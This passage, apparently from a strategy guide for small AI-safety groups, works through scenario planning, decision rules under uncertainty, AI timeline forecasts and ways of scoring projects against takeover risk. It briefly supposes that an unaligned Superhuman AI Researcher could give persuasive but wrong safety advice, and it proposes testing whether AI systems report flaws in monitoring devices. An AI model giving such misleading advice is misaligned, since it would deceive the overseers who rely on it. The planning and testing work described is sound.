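The quickest way to reduce the number of combinations is to allow each parameter fewer values. With yes-or-no answers, ten parameters give only 1,024 combinations. Planners can also drop parameters that matter mainly through their effect on others. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did both. Among the 25 parameters it started with, it dropped a global recession because a recession would matter mostly by reducing AI companies' funding. It dropped job losses because they would mostly result from what AI could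 do. Nine yes-or-no questions remained, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions give 512 combinations (2⁹), whereas 25 would have given more than 33 million.

Next, CFG discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all the combinations, so a few rules can shorten the list considerably. One rule was that the United States and China wouldn't enter an AI arms race unless AI had automated AI research, since only explosive progress would make AI a national security priority. This removed 128 of the 512 combinations. But the rule is a judgement about governments, and a government might start a crash programme because it *expected* automated research, years before anyone achieved it.

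Another rule excluded futures with no treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the US lead over China is less than a year. These two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. But if "less than a year" includes no lead at all, a Chinese leader would satisfy both, so the rule may have removed a future that planners would want to see. CFG also left out the case where powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread without large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the list had to stay manageable. Anyone using the scenarios to decide whether to restrict such models would need to add that case back.

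CFG grouped what was left into about ten storylines. It then revised them using feedback from 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, leaving out people who worked for AI companies. CFG had assumed, for example, that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers argued that it could also settle into a long standoff, so the final version has both endings.

Other planners keep all their parameters and map how the parameters affect one another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Sam Clarke and colleagues, links 26 parameters in a diagram, so that a planner can trace how a change in one affects the chance of catastrophe. Convergence considers this approach fragile, because it takes a lot of work to get right and a diagram of causes and effects is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

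### Scenarios from a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used expert ratings and an algorithm to narrow down the possible scenarios. Their 14 parameters, with three or four values each, made 15,116,544 combinations. They asked people at universities, AI companies, defence organisations and online alignment forums to rate the likelihood and impact of each value. They received 79 sets of answers about likelihood but only 42 about impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

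Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each pair of values, and the algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores. The researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves, and they chose four, each representing a possible future. In the mildest, countries turn inward and advanced AI is more than forty years away. In the second, companies and blocs of nations compete while technology changes faster than institutions can manage. In the third, networks of modest AI systems together become hard to control. In the fourth, AI capability leaps suddenly during an arms race.

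The likelihood ratings are not probabilities, although the paper often writes them as percentages. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving within 20 years at 0.42, in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and in more than 40 years at 0.43. At most one of these can be true, so probabilities could add up to no more than 1, but the ratings add up to 1.51. The averages for pairs are even harder to interpret. Artificial general intelligence got 0.51 and a competitive transition to it got 0.55, so the pair got the average, 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could be no higher than 0.51, and it would be 0.28 if the two were independent.

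Because the algorithm sorts by score, two developments can land in the same future only because people rated them similarly. The survey told respondents to rate each value independently, so it did not ask how the 14 parameters, which form 91 pairs, are connected. There is good reason to ask experts about these connections. Experts who disagree about dates may still agree about what would follow from an early date, and scenarios built on such agreement might be more reliable than the forecasts themselves. Kilian and colleagues say that they wanted to show the breadth of plausible futures rather than predict one, and their results are much better suited to showing that breadth.

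### Choosing between projects without knowing the odds

Once the group has a few scenarios, it still has to choose a project. The scores below are invented. Each score is how much a project would achieve if a given scenario came about, so it already combines the group's leverage with the stakes.

| Project | Halt negotiated | National project | Private race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verifying a halt | 10 | 1 | 0 |
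| Security of AI models | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Advice to a leading company | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The group can choose by regret, which is the gap between what a project achieves in a scenario and what the best project on the list would have achieved there. If the group works on security and governments negotiate a halt, it scores 4 when it could have scored 10, so its regret is 6.

| Project | Halt negotiated | National project | Private race | Largest regret |
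|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verifying a halt | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Security of AI models | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Advice to a leading company | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The rule is to pick the project whose largest regret is smallest, which here is security. Nobody has to estimate a probability.

The other way is to compare expected values. If h is the chance of a negotiated halt and the other two scenarios are equally likely, verification is worth 10h + 1 × (1 − h) ÷ 2, or 0.5 + 9.5h. Security is worth 4h + (6 + 5) × (1 − h) ÷ 2, or 5.5 − 1.5h. The two are equal when 11h = 5, so verification is worth more once a halt is more than about 45% likely.

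If one researcher thinks a halt has a 5% chance and another thinks 30%, both estimates are below this threshold, so they can both support security and stop debating the number. Convergence recommends scenario planning partly because it shows which forecasts are worth making. But the threshold depends on the scores. If the staff have overrated security by one point in every scenario, the threshold falls from 45% to 36%.

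Expected value is the better rule when a group has probabilities it would defend to an outsider. The regret rule suits a group whose staff can't agree on the odds even roughly, or one that couldn't recover from a large mistake. But it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a near-certainty. Suppose a private race is 90% likely and the other scenarios 5% each. Advice to a company would be worth 7.3 on average and security only 5.0, but a group following the regret rule would still choose security.

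Adding a project that the group won't choose can also change the regret rule's result. Suppose a colleague proposes a public campaign that would score 14 if governments negotiate a halt, 0 under a national project and −1 in a private race. Security now scores 10 less than the best option if a halt comes, so its largest regret rises to 10. The campaign's largest regret is 9 and verification's is still 8, so the rule now selects verification, even though the scores for verification and security haven't changed. A group that uses the rule should therefore settle its list of serious options first, and check whether small changes to the list would change the result.

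### What people do when they act the scenarios out

A table of scores is only useful if the planners have thought of the right scenarios and how people would behave in them. A game can reveal some of what they missed. In *Intelligence Rising*, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large AI companies. In each two-year turn, a team takes up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep its moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. AI can advance until it changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

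The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. In at least 39 of them, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Three facilitators each wrote down what they had learnt, then sorted their notes into themes in a session led by a fourth co-author.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, but they often broke these agreements. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Games often ended better when players paused earlier, before anyone was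 close to such a system.

These patterns are suggestive, but the 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 independent observations would be. It is no surprise that governments usually lagged, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The facilitators thought that teams playing China tended to take safety seriously, but most players came from Europe or the United States and were guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. The three facilitators had also helped design the game and write the paper, and they compared notes during the four years. They filled in record forms for only 17 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Players also knew that they wouldn't live in the world they created, which may have made them more willing to gamble on an unsafe system.

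For all these reasons, a game can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not how often real governments would attack one another or how much a treaty would reduce the risk. Anyone who leaves that chain of events out of a plan then has to explain why it wouldn't happen. Even so, players mostly explore the world the game's designers imagined. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* represented big companies, but small startups produced many of the most innovative AI systems of those years. The designers also made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. By 2024 they acknowledged that the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than their own estimates.

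### Twenty policies for five futures

CFG's *The future of AI* describes five futures, each with two endings, which CFG used to test policies. In Plateau, progress slows and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for supremacy. In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of danger pushes governments to cooperate. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development. CFG chose not to say how likely each future is, so a reader can apply the regret rule directly but needs probabilities from other sources to calculate expected values.

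For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven of the think tank's staff scored more than forty policies for Europe on urgency, political prospects and difficulty, and considered how each would perform in all five futures. They kept twenty, including higher pay for AI experts in government, AI-powered cyber defence, and a jointly governed European research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

It is hard to tell how strict the test was. The staff also considered their own confidence in each policy and votes for their favourites, so some policies may have failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. And a determined analyst can find a use for almost any policy. In its note on a unified European capital market, CFG calls the policy critical in two futures, essential in a third, important in a fourth and valuable, though less urgent, in the fifth.

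A bigger problem is that CFG's staff scored the twenty policies one at a time, although CFG presents them as a system and warns that leaving some out undermines the rest. CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture how the policies depend on one another. The research centre, for example, would need the new computing sites that another policy is meant to provide. If governments agree to the centre but never build the sites, a policy that looked robust in the scoring could fail in all five futures.

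Better security at AI developers has the most consistent support. Delaney and colleagues found that it suits almost all of their nine strategic visions. Theft was common in *Intelligence Rising*, and in its list of parameters, CFG says weak security could let China catch up quickly or put powerful models into public hands. These findings aren't fully independent, because people in this small field consult one another. Better security may not suit deterrence by threat of sabotage, which fails if security is too good.

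Even a goal that suits every scenario may be a poor choice for the example group. AI companies already have commercial reasons to protect their models, and the group has no authority over those companies. It would have to find a part of the problem that companies neglect and outsiders can study, such as what a security standard should require.

### The case for backing one route

A robust project may be mediocre in every scenario. In the invented table, security is the best choice in only one of the three scenarios. If governments negotiate a halt, it scores 4 when 10 is possible, and in a private race it scores 5 when 8 is possible. CFG says its list favours robust, feasible measures over ones that suit a particular scenario, so the list could omit a policy that would be very valuable in one future.

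CFG was advising governments, which have to deal with whichever scenario occurs and have enough staff to prepare for several. A nonprofit with ten researchers is one of many organisations, so if it prepares for a halt and a private race happens instead, the world loses little as long as other groups have prepared for the race. But if every group chooses the same robust project, nobody will have a verification method ready when diplomats ask for one. For the world as a whole, it can make sense for each group to take a risk that would look reckless if it were the only one working on the problem.

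A small group could try to hedge by dividing its staff. With three researchers on verification and seven on security, its largest regret would be 4.5, lower than for any single project in the original table. That assumes three people achieve three tenths of what ten would. But three people may be too few to design a monitoring device, test whether an engineer can cheat it, and explain it to officials. If they achieve nothing, the group will have spent 30% of its budget without getting a hedge. Specialists also get better with time, and officials are more likely to call someone who has worked on one problem for five years than someone who has written one report on each of five problems.

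Specialising in one scenario is also risky. A group that has hired verification experts and told its funders that a halt is possible will be slow to notice that a halt has become unlikely. It may also have picked the wrong scenario from the start, and the record of past forecasts gives it little reason to be confident. Specialising therefore makes most sense when the group has a rare skill, few others cover that scenario, and the work would still be useful if the scenario never came.

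Verification may meet the last condition better than the invented scores suggest. CFG kept verification infrastructure among its twenty policies, including tools such as secure computation and logs that reveal tampering. An engineer who can build these could also help protect AI models from theft. The example group could specialise in verification and write down in advance what would make it stop. For example, its engineers would move to security if after two years no major government has shown interest in limiting AI development, or if chips become so easy to make that nobody can track them.

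## How should effort be split between early and late arrival of advanced AI?

A two-year trial of verification work makes sense only if the ten-person example group has two years before advanced AI arrives. Some forecasters now expect AI to take over the work of AI researchers in 2027, while one panel of experts expects very general AI around the middle of the century. The group has to decide how much effort to put into work that pays off within a year or two, and how much to put into training, contacts and research that take longer.

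### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* and revises its forecasts several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, by which he thinks this AI is as likely as not to have arrived, was mid-2028. Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both dates were about a year and a half earlier than the ones they gave in January.

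In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would amount to an Automated Coder. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone around May 2028. The AI Futures Project also derived a doubling time of about three and a half months from surveys of Anthropic's staff. That would bring the date forward to November 2027, although staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

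On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

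Two broader sets of forecasts predate METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates below come from its question list in late July.

| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
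| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

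Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. AI could take over research inside one company years before it outperformed most lawyers and accountants. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although some groups are trying to do so. But definitions can't explain the whole gap between the last row and the experts' 2050, because both describe AI that can do nearly all office work.

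The evidence behind the November forecasts is also hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work is much messier than the well-specified tests METR used to measure progress. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which, from June to October, the length of research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than such forecasts imply.

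In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the new forecasts have moved in the right direction, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback for AI taking longer. That is sensible advice because the forecasts change quickly. He quotes Lifland as moving his median for this milestone from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of one report, and another report could move it back. A group can't hire and retrain people every quarter, so it should look for a split that would still make sense if the dates shifted by a few years.

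### Why early arrival may deserve extra weight

Few people are ready for an early arrival. If AI takes over AI research next year, the people already working on its dangers will be a large share of everyone who ever gets to work on them, so each person's work will matter more. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that an early arrival is easier to plan for, because people have a better idea of how developers will build the AI and which governments will matter. Switching from urgent work to slow work is also easier than the reverse. A group that prepared for 2027 can start a training programme in 2028 if advanced AI hasn't arrived, but a group that planned for 2040 can't train experts in a month.

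Beliefs about how likely catastrophe is can favour work on either early or late arrival. Delaney points out that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in an unusually early arrival, which is a reason to focus on it. But someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AI comes soon may prefer to work on a later arrival, where success is still possible. He judges the case for working on early arrival a bit stronger, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. He admits this is very simplistic.

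A post on the blog Multiplier quantifies the argument. It starts with AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then weights each period by how much one person's work would matter then.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
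| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The post's example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without the weights, they would lose 15 points while studying and gain 18 afterwards (40% of the next 45), so the degree is worth taking. With the weights, they would lose 44 points and gain only about 17.

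According to the post, its weights may be "totally wrong", since they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. However, an early weight well below 3 would still change the advice. If the weight for 2029–2036 stays at 1, any early weight above 1.2 is enough, because 1.2 × 15 equals 1 × 18.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the general preference for focusing on early arrival. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their measure of leverage includes the stakes, so it corresponds to d × v in the earlier formula. As in the S × F model, improving the future is worth more when survival is more likely, and raising the odds of survival is worth more when the future would be better.

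Taylor and MacAskill each gave probabilities to four conditions to estimate how well the future would go without a takeover. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything doesn't happen | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
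| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and bargain successfully | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four multiplied together | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

(For 2045 they published totals of 0.14 and 0.043, which don't quite match their own factors.)

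Taylor and MacAskill both estimate that preventing a takeover is worth more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 or 2045. Taylor puts the value about 30% higher in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill about 55% higher. They expect AI to improve very quickly if it arrives in 2027, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power before institutions could react. By 2045, they think China is about as likely to lead as the United States, and they expect power to be more concentrated if China leads.

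Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, they should focus on arrival in 2027 only if they could reduce the risk in that case by more than about 1.5 points. He and Taylor find it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately would meet that condition. They recommend that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because it takes time to find good uses for large sums. For work on making the future better if humanity survives, they tentatively recommend focusing on 2045, since a takeover seems less likely if society has longer to prepare.

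A later arrival also gives the field time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor say that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's people and much of its money, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, the community's resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other funders would probably spend more too, leaving fewer good opportunities. The community might also have less influence by then, especially if a government took over AI development or the leading projects moved to China.

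The probabilities are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they might have rated 2027 highest. The best date in the table is at most about 1.75 times as valuable as the worst, whereas Multiplier counts work before 2029 nine times as heavily as work after 2036. So for anyone trying to prevent a takeover, whether early work achieves that much more matters more than which date would lead to the best future.

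### Some kinds of work keep better than others

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord argued that the best time to work on a risk depends on the kind of work. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may find that developers have switched to another, or that companies would have solved the problem anyway. Work that depends on knowing the final systems is therefore usually worth more when those systems are close.

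Other work is more valuable when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and someone who recruits a colleague early gains all the colleague's later work. Some research also has to happen in stages, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this last effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

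He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction had ten times as much. But he was assuming that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. He suggested that an hour spent on recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, one hour takes about 25 years to become a hundred, and reaches only 1.7 after three years. If the November forecasts are right, recruitment has lost most of its advantage, and most of the reason to postpone specific research has gone.

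Even in 2014, Ord wanted some direct research to start early, because it could show whether a danger was real and make the subject respectable to academics. A commenter added that people who want to do research are drawn to interesting research, and that endless planning brings in people who like planning instead. A small group therefore doesn't need a separate training programme, because new staff can learn by helping with work that matters now.

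### Training or direct work?

Suppose the example group is choosing between direct work, such as testing a device that monitors data centres, and training new researchers. These invented scores show how much each would achieve depending on when advanced AI arrives.

| Project | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 0.2 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the chances of early, middle and late arrival are 30%, 40% and 30%, training is worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.56, which is more than direct work. If they are 70%, 20% and 10%, training is worth 0.74, which is less than direct work. When a middle arrival is twice as likely as a late one, the two projects are worth the same at a 56% chance of early arrival.

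This comparison treats a unit of work as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. With Multiplier's weights of 3, 1 and ⅓ for early, middle and late arrival, direct work beats training by 1.4 to 1.08 even on the 30%, 40% and 30% forecast. Two colleagues can therefore agree about dates and still disagree about whether to train anyone. They would make more progress by discussing how much the group could achieve if AI arrives early, for example whether any official would use its device within a year.

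The arithmetic favours putting all ten people on one project only because it assumes that the tenth person adds as much as the first. In practice, the device might need six engineers, and a seventh might mostly get in the way. The remaining staff could supervise trainees on smaller parts of the same project. MacAskill and Taylor note that direct work aimed at an early arrival also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later. They warn, though, that a group sometimes loses out by postponing slow work. If the example group wants trusted contacts in China by 2035, it may need to start making them now.

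People should also specialise according to their positions. Delaney suggests that staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and high-school students on later arrival, even if they all agree on the forecast. The example group's experienced engineers are closer to the company and government staff, and a new graduate is somewhere in between.

### Spending money now or saving it

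Investment returns alone are a weak reason to save. Ord expected investments to grow by a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. At 3% a year, savings would grow by only 27% in eight years.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the decisive events happen before the group spends its savings, which would make the money useless. A dollar that grows to $1.27 over eight years is then worth 0.5 × $1.27, or about 63 cents, on average. Saving is better only if a dollar will buy at least 1.6 times as much useful work in eight years as it does now. If the chance is 70%, a dollar must buy at least 2.6 times as much.

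A dollar might well buy that much, because AI could do some of the work. MacAskill and Taylor point out that once AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. Funders could have years to use this labour on safety research if AI improves slowly after that point. But if superintelligence follows within months, as MacAskill and Taylor expect in the 2027 case, funders will have little time to spend the money.

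The choice also depends on how much money is available. MacAskill and Taylor doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars if advanced AI were only a year or two away, so a very rich funder gives up little by saving some of its money. The example group, by contrast, already has staff who could use another $300,000 this year. Where a funder keeps its savings also matters. Shares in leading AI companies would probably do best if advanced AI arrived soon, which is when the money would be hardest to spend well, and they could crash if progress stalled.

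### When AI can do the research

Ord gave better tools as one reason to delay specific research, and AI that does research would be an extreme case. Suppose a report takes one of the group's researchers a year to write, and AI could produce an equally good one in a week in 2029. Writing it in 2027 would only give people the report two years earlier. That could matter a great deal if diplomats are negotiating in 2028, but not if nobody reads it until 2030. A group could reasonably postpone long literature reviews and routine programming unless somebody needs them soon.

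Postponing the work that people must do before they can rely on AI researchers would be much riskier. Somebody has to decide which questions to give them and how to tell a good answer from a persuasive wrong one. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, so its safety advice could be untrustworthy just when people most wanted to use it. The example group's engineers could start now by collecting monitoring devices with known flaws and testing whether AI systems find and report the flaws. These tests would be useful even if AI took another twenty years to match the engineers, provided the group kept adding harder ones.

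## How can a group compare possible projects?

The ten-person example group could collect flawed monitoring devices, draft treaty clauses, write a security standard or train newcomers, but it can't do all of these well. Many funders and career advisers in the field compare options by asking how big a problem is (scale), how little others are doing about it (neglectedness), and how much progress extra work would bring (tractability). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with the original method and gives a stricter version that turns each question into a ratio.

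### Three ratios

The ratios multiply together like this:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars) = good done ÷ extra dollars

A group can compare projects by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra person or dollar. When the group multiplies the three, the share solved and the percentage increase cancel, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The last column of the invented example uses 80,000 Hours' scoring system.

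| Ratio | Question | Answer for research on verifying a halt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | What would solving the whole problem achieve? | Existential risk falls by 1 percentage point | 14 |
| Tractability | How much would a doubling of resources solve? | 2% | 4.6 |
| Neglectedness | How much do people spend on it now? | $50 million a year | 6.6 |

An extra $1 million would raise spending by 2%, which is a fiftieth of a doubling. It would therefore solve 0.04% of the problem and lower existential risk by 4 in a million.

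80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores, in which two extra points mean a tenfold increase, so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the ratios. The example scores 25.2, which 80,000 Hours converts to a reduction in existential risk of about 0.4 in a million from one extra person. That matches the direct calculation if a person costs $100,000.

A group that marks each factor out of ten by impression can't compare projects by adding the marks. A huge, ignored problem that nobody can do anything about might get 10 for size, 10 for neglect and 0 for tractability, for a total of 20. A problem with three sixes would get only 18, even though it is the only one of the two where work would do any good.

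Scoring the factors separately also makes it easy to count the same thing twice. If staff judge tractability by how much an extra $1 million would achieve, their estimate already reflects how crowded the field is. Suppose $1 million would solve 1% of either of two equally large problems, one of which receives $1 million a year and the other $100 million. The money would do equal good in either, but multiplying by neglectedness as well would rate the first a hundred times higher.

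A group also has to define the problem the same way in all three ratios. If it takes scale from "AI security" and neglectedness from "tamper-proof seals for chip racks", it could get a very high score that describes neither problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more pressing by redefining it, because a well-chosen narrow problem usually scores higher than a broad one. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. It also doesn't believe some of its own scores, which imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another.

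### The next dollar and the people who spend it

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks each doubling of resources usually produces about the same amount of progress. If so, an extra $1 million would achieve about ten times as much in a field that has $10 million as in one that has $100 million.

The rule of diminishing returns applies to whole fields. Returns can rise inside one organisation, since five engineers may build nothing that works until a sixth joins. The example group should therefore ask what its next $300,000 would achieve, given what others already fund. Past spending in a field may have achieved a great deal and still left nothing for a newcomer to do.

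Low spending on a problem can also be a warning that it is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours gives the example of research into the causes of ageing, which few institutes pursue, partly because many scientists think the problem is too difficult. Some spending is also easy to miss, such as what AI companies pay to protect their models, so a small budget labelled "safety" doesn't mean that little work is going on.

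Forethought argues that tractability varies less than the other two factors. If doubling the resources solves 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or 1,024 times the resources, for the same progress. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and such problems must be rare. Most problems that look tractable at all should therefore differ in tractability by no more than about a hundredfold. This is a reasonable guess about a large field with many ways to make progress, but a single project could have a tractability of zero, for example if it promotes a treaty clause that no diplomat wants.

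The group's own skills can matter as much as the problem. 80,000 Hours adds as many as four points for personal fit, and says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. It requires a four-point gap before it trusts a ranking of problems, so fit could cancel a lead that large. A team of engineers therefore shouldn't switch to lobbying just because lobbying scored slightly higher.

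Rethink Priorities, a think tank, commissioned Michael Dickens to review the whole field of AI safety and find neglected projects, and he publicly explained how he chose. He narrowed the task to two areas: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He left out technical research because it had more money, and funders with more expertise than his were already searching it for neglected ideas. He left out policy research partly because of an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate.

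The three-to-one ratio shows that advocates are scarcer, but it doesn't show how much one more advocate would achieve. Dickens gives other arguments, including that research pays off slowly and that advanced AI may come soon. He admits that people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why they believe this.

Dickens's case for animal work relies heavily on neglectedness. He supposes that even AI aligned with human values has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. Work on that danger gets much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety gets, so if value per dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, the animal work is a better use of money. He calls this an extremely basic case. It assumes that the next dollar would make as much progress on one problem as on the other, and their relative progress per dollar is the hardest of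 the three ratios to estimate.

### An estimate for one study

For a single project, the group can instead multiply together the chances of each step that leads from a report to its effect. For example, a study of how inspectors could verify limits on AI training might take one researcher a year and cost $300,000. All the figures are invented, and the top of each range is ten times the bottom.

| Factor | Best guess | Range |
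|---|---|---|
| The study is right and useful | 30% | 9% to 90% |
| Someone then acts on it | 5% | 1.5% to 15% |
| Fall in existential risk if they do | 0.1 percentage point | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Nobody else would have done it | 50% | 10% to 100% |
| All four multiplied together | 7.5 in a million | 0.04 to 405 in a million |

The best guess is 25 in a million per $1 million. But each of the four factors has a tenfold range, so the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest. The four guesses are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the answer lies between about 0.45 and 36 in a million, which is still an eightyfold range. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because somebody who is hopeful about one factor is likely to be hopeful about the rest.

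The estimate also looks generous next to others. The three ratios gave 4 in a million per $1 million for the whole verification field, so the study would have to reduce risk six times as much per dollar as additional spending on the field. The study's estimate is also 250 times the higher of the two that Tarsney gathered, which was 1 in 10 million per $1 million. Even the bottom of the study's range is slightly above that figure. A well-chosen project could beat Tarsney's average, but the 0.1 percentage point is suspect, partly because a hundred measures that good would remove ten percentage points of risk.

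If a group estimates the value of twenty projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one that it has overrated. 80,000 Hours starts by assuming that a project isn't very effective, and revises that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies.

A project's possible harm can cancel its expected benefit. The study has a 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.75% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage point. If it also has a 0.75% chance of raising the risk by the same amount, for instance by showing a government how to hide a training run from inspectors, its expected value is zero. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.75% chance of harm from a 0.1% chance, so the staff would do better to list the ways the study could backfire and remove the ones they can, perhaps by leaving evasion methods out of the published version.

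The estimate has faults, but it shows where to improve the project. Raising the study's chance of being right and useful from 30% to 100% would make it a little over three times as valuable. The chance that someone acts on the study is only 5%, which leaves far more room for improvement. Before writing anything, the researcher could look for an official who needs the answer and ask what form it should take.

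### When to pay for more information

Information is useful for a decision only if it could change what the group chooses. Suppose the group can spend next year's $3 million on either the security of AI models, which the staff value at 5 units of good, or a monitoring device. The device would be worth 10 units if governments let inspectors install it and 1 unit if they didn't. The staff put the chance of permission at 30%, so the device is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units on average, and they would choose security.

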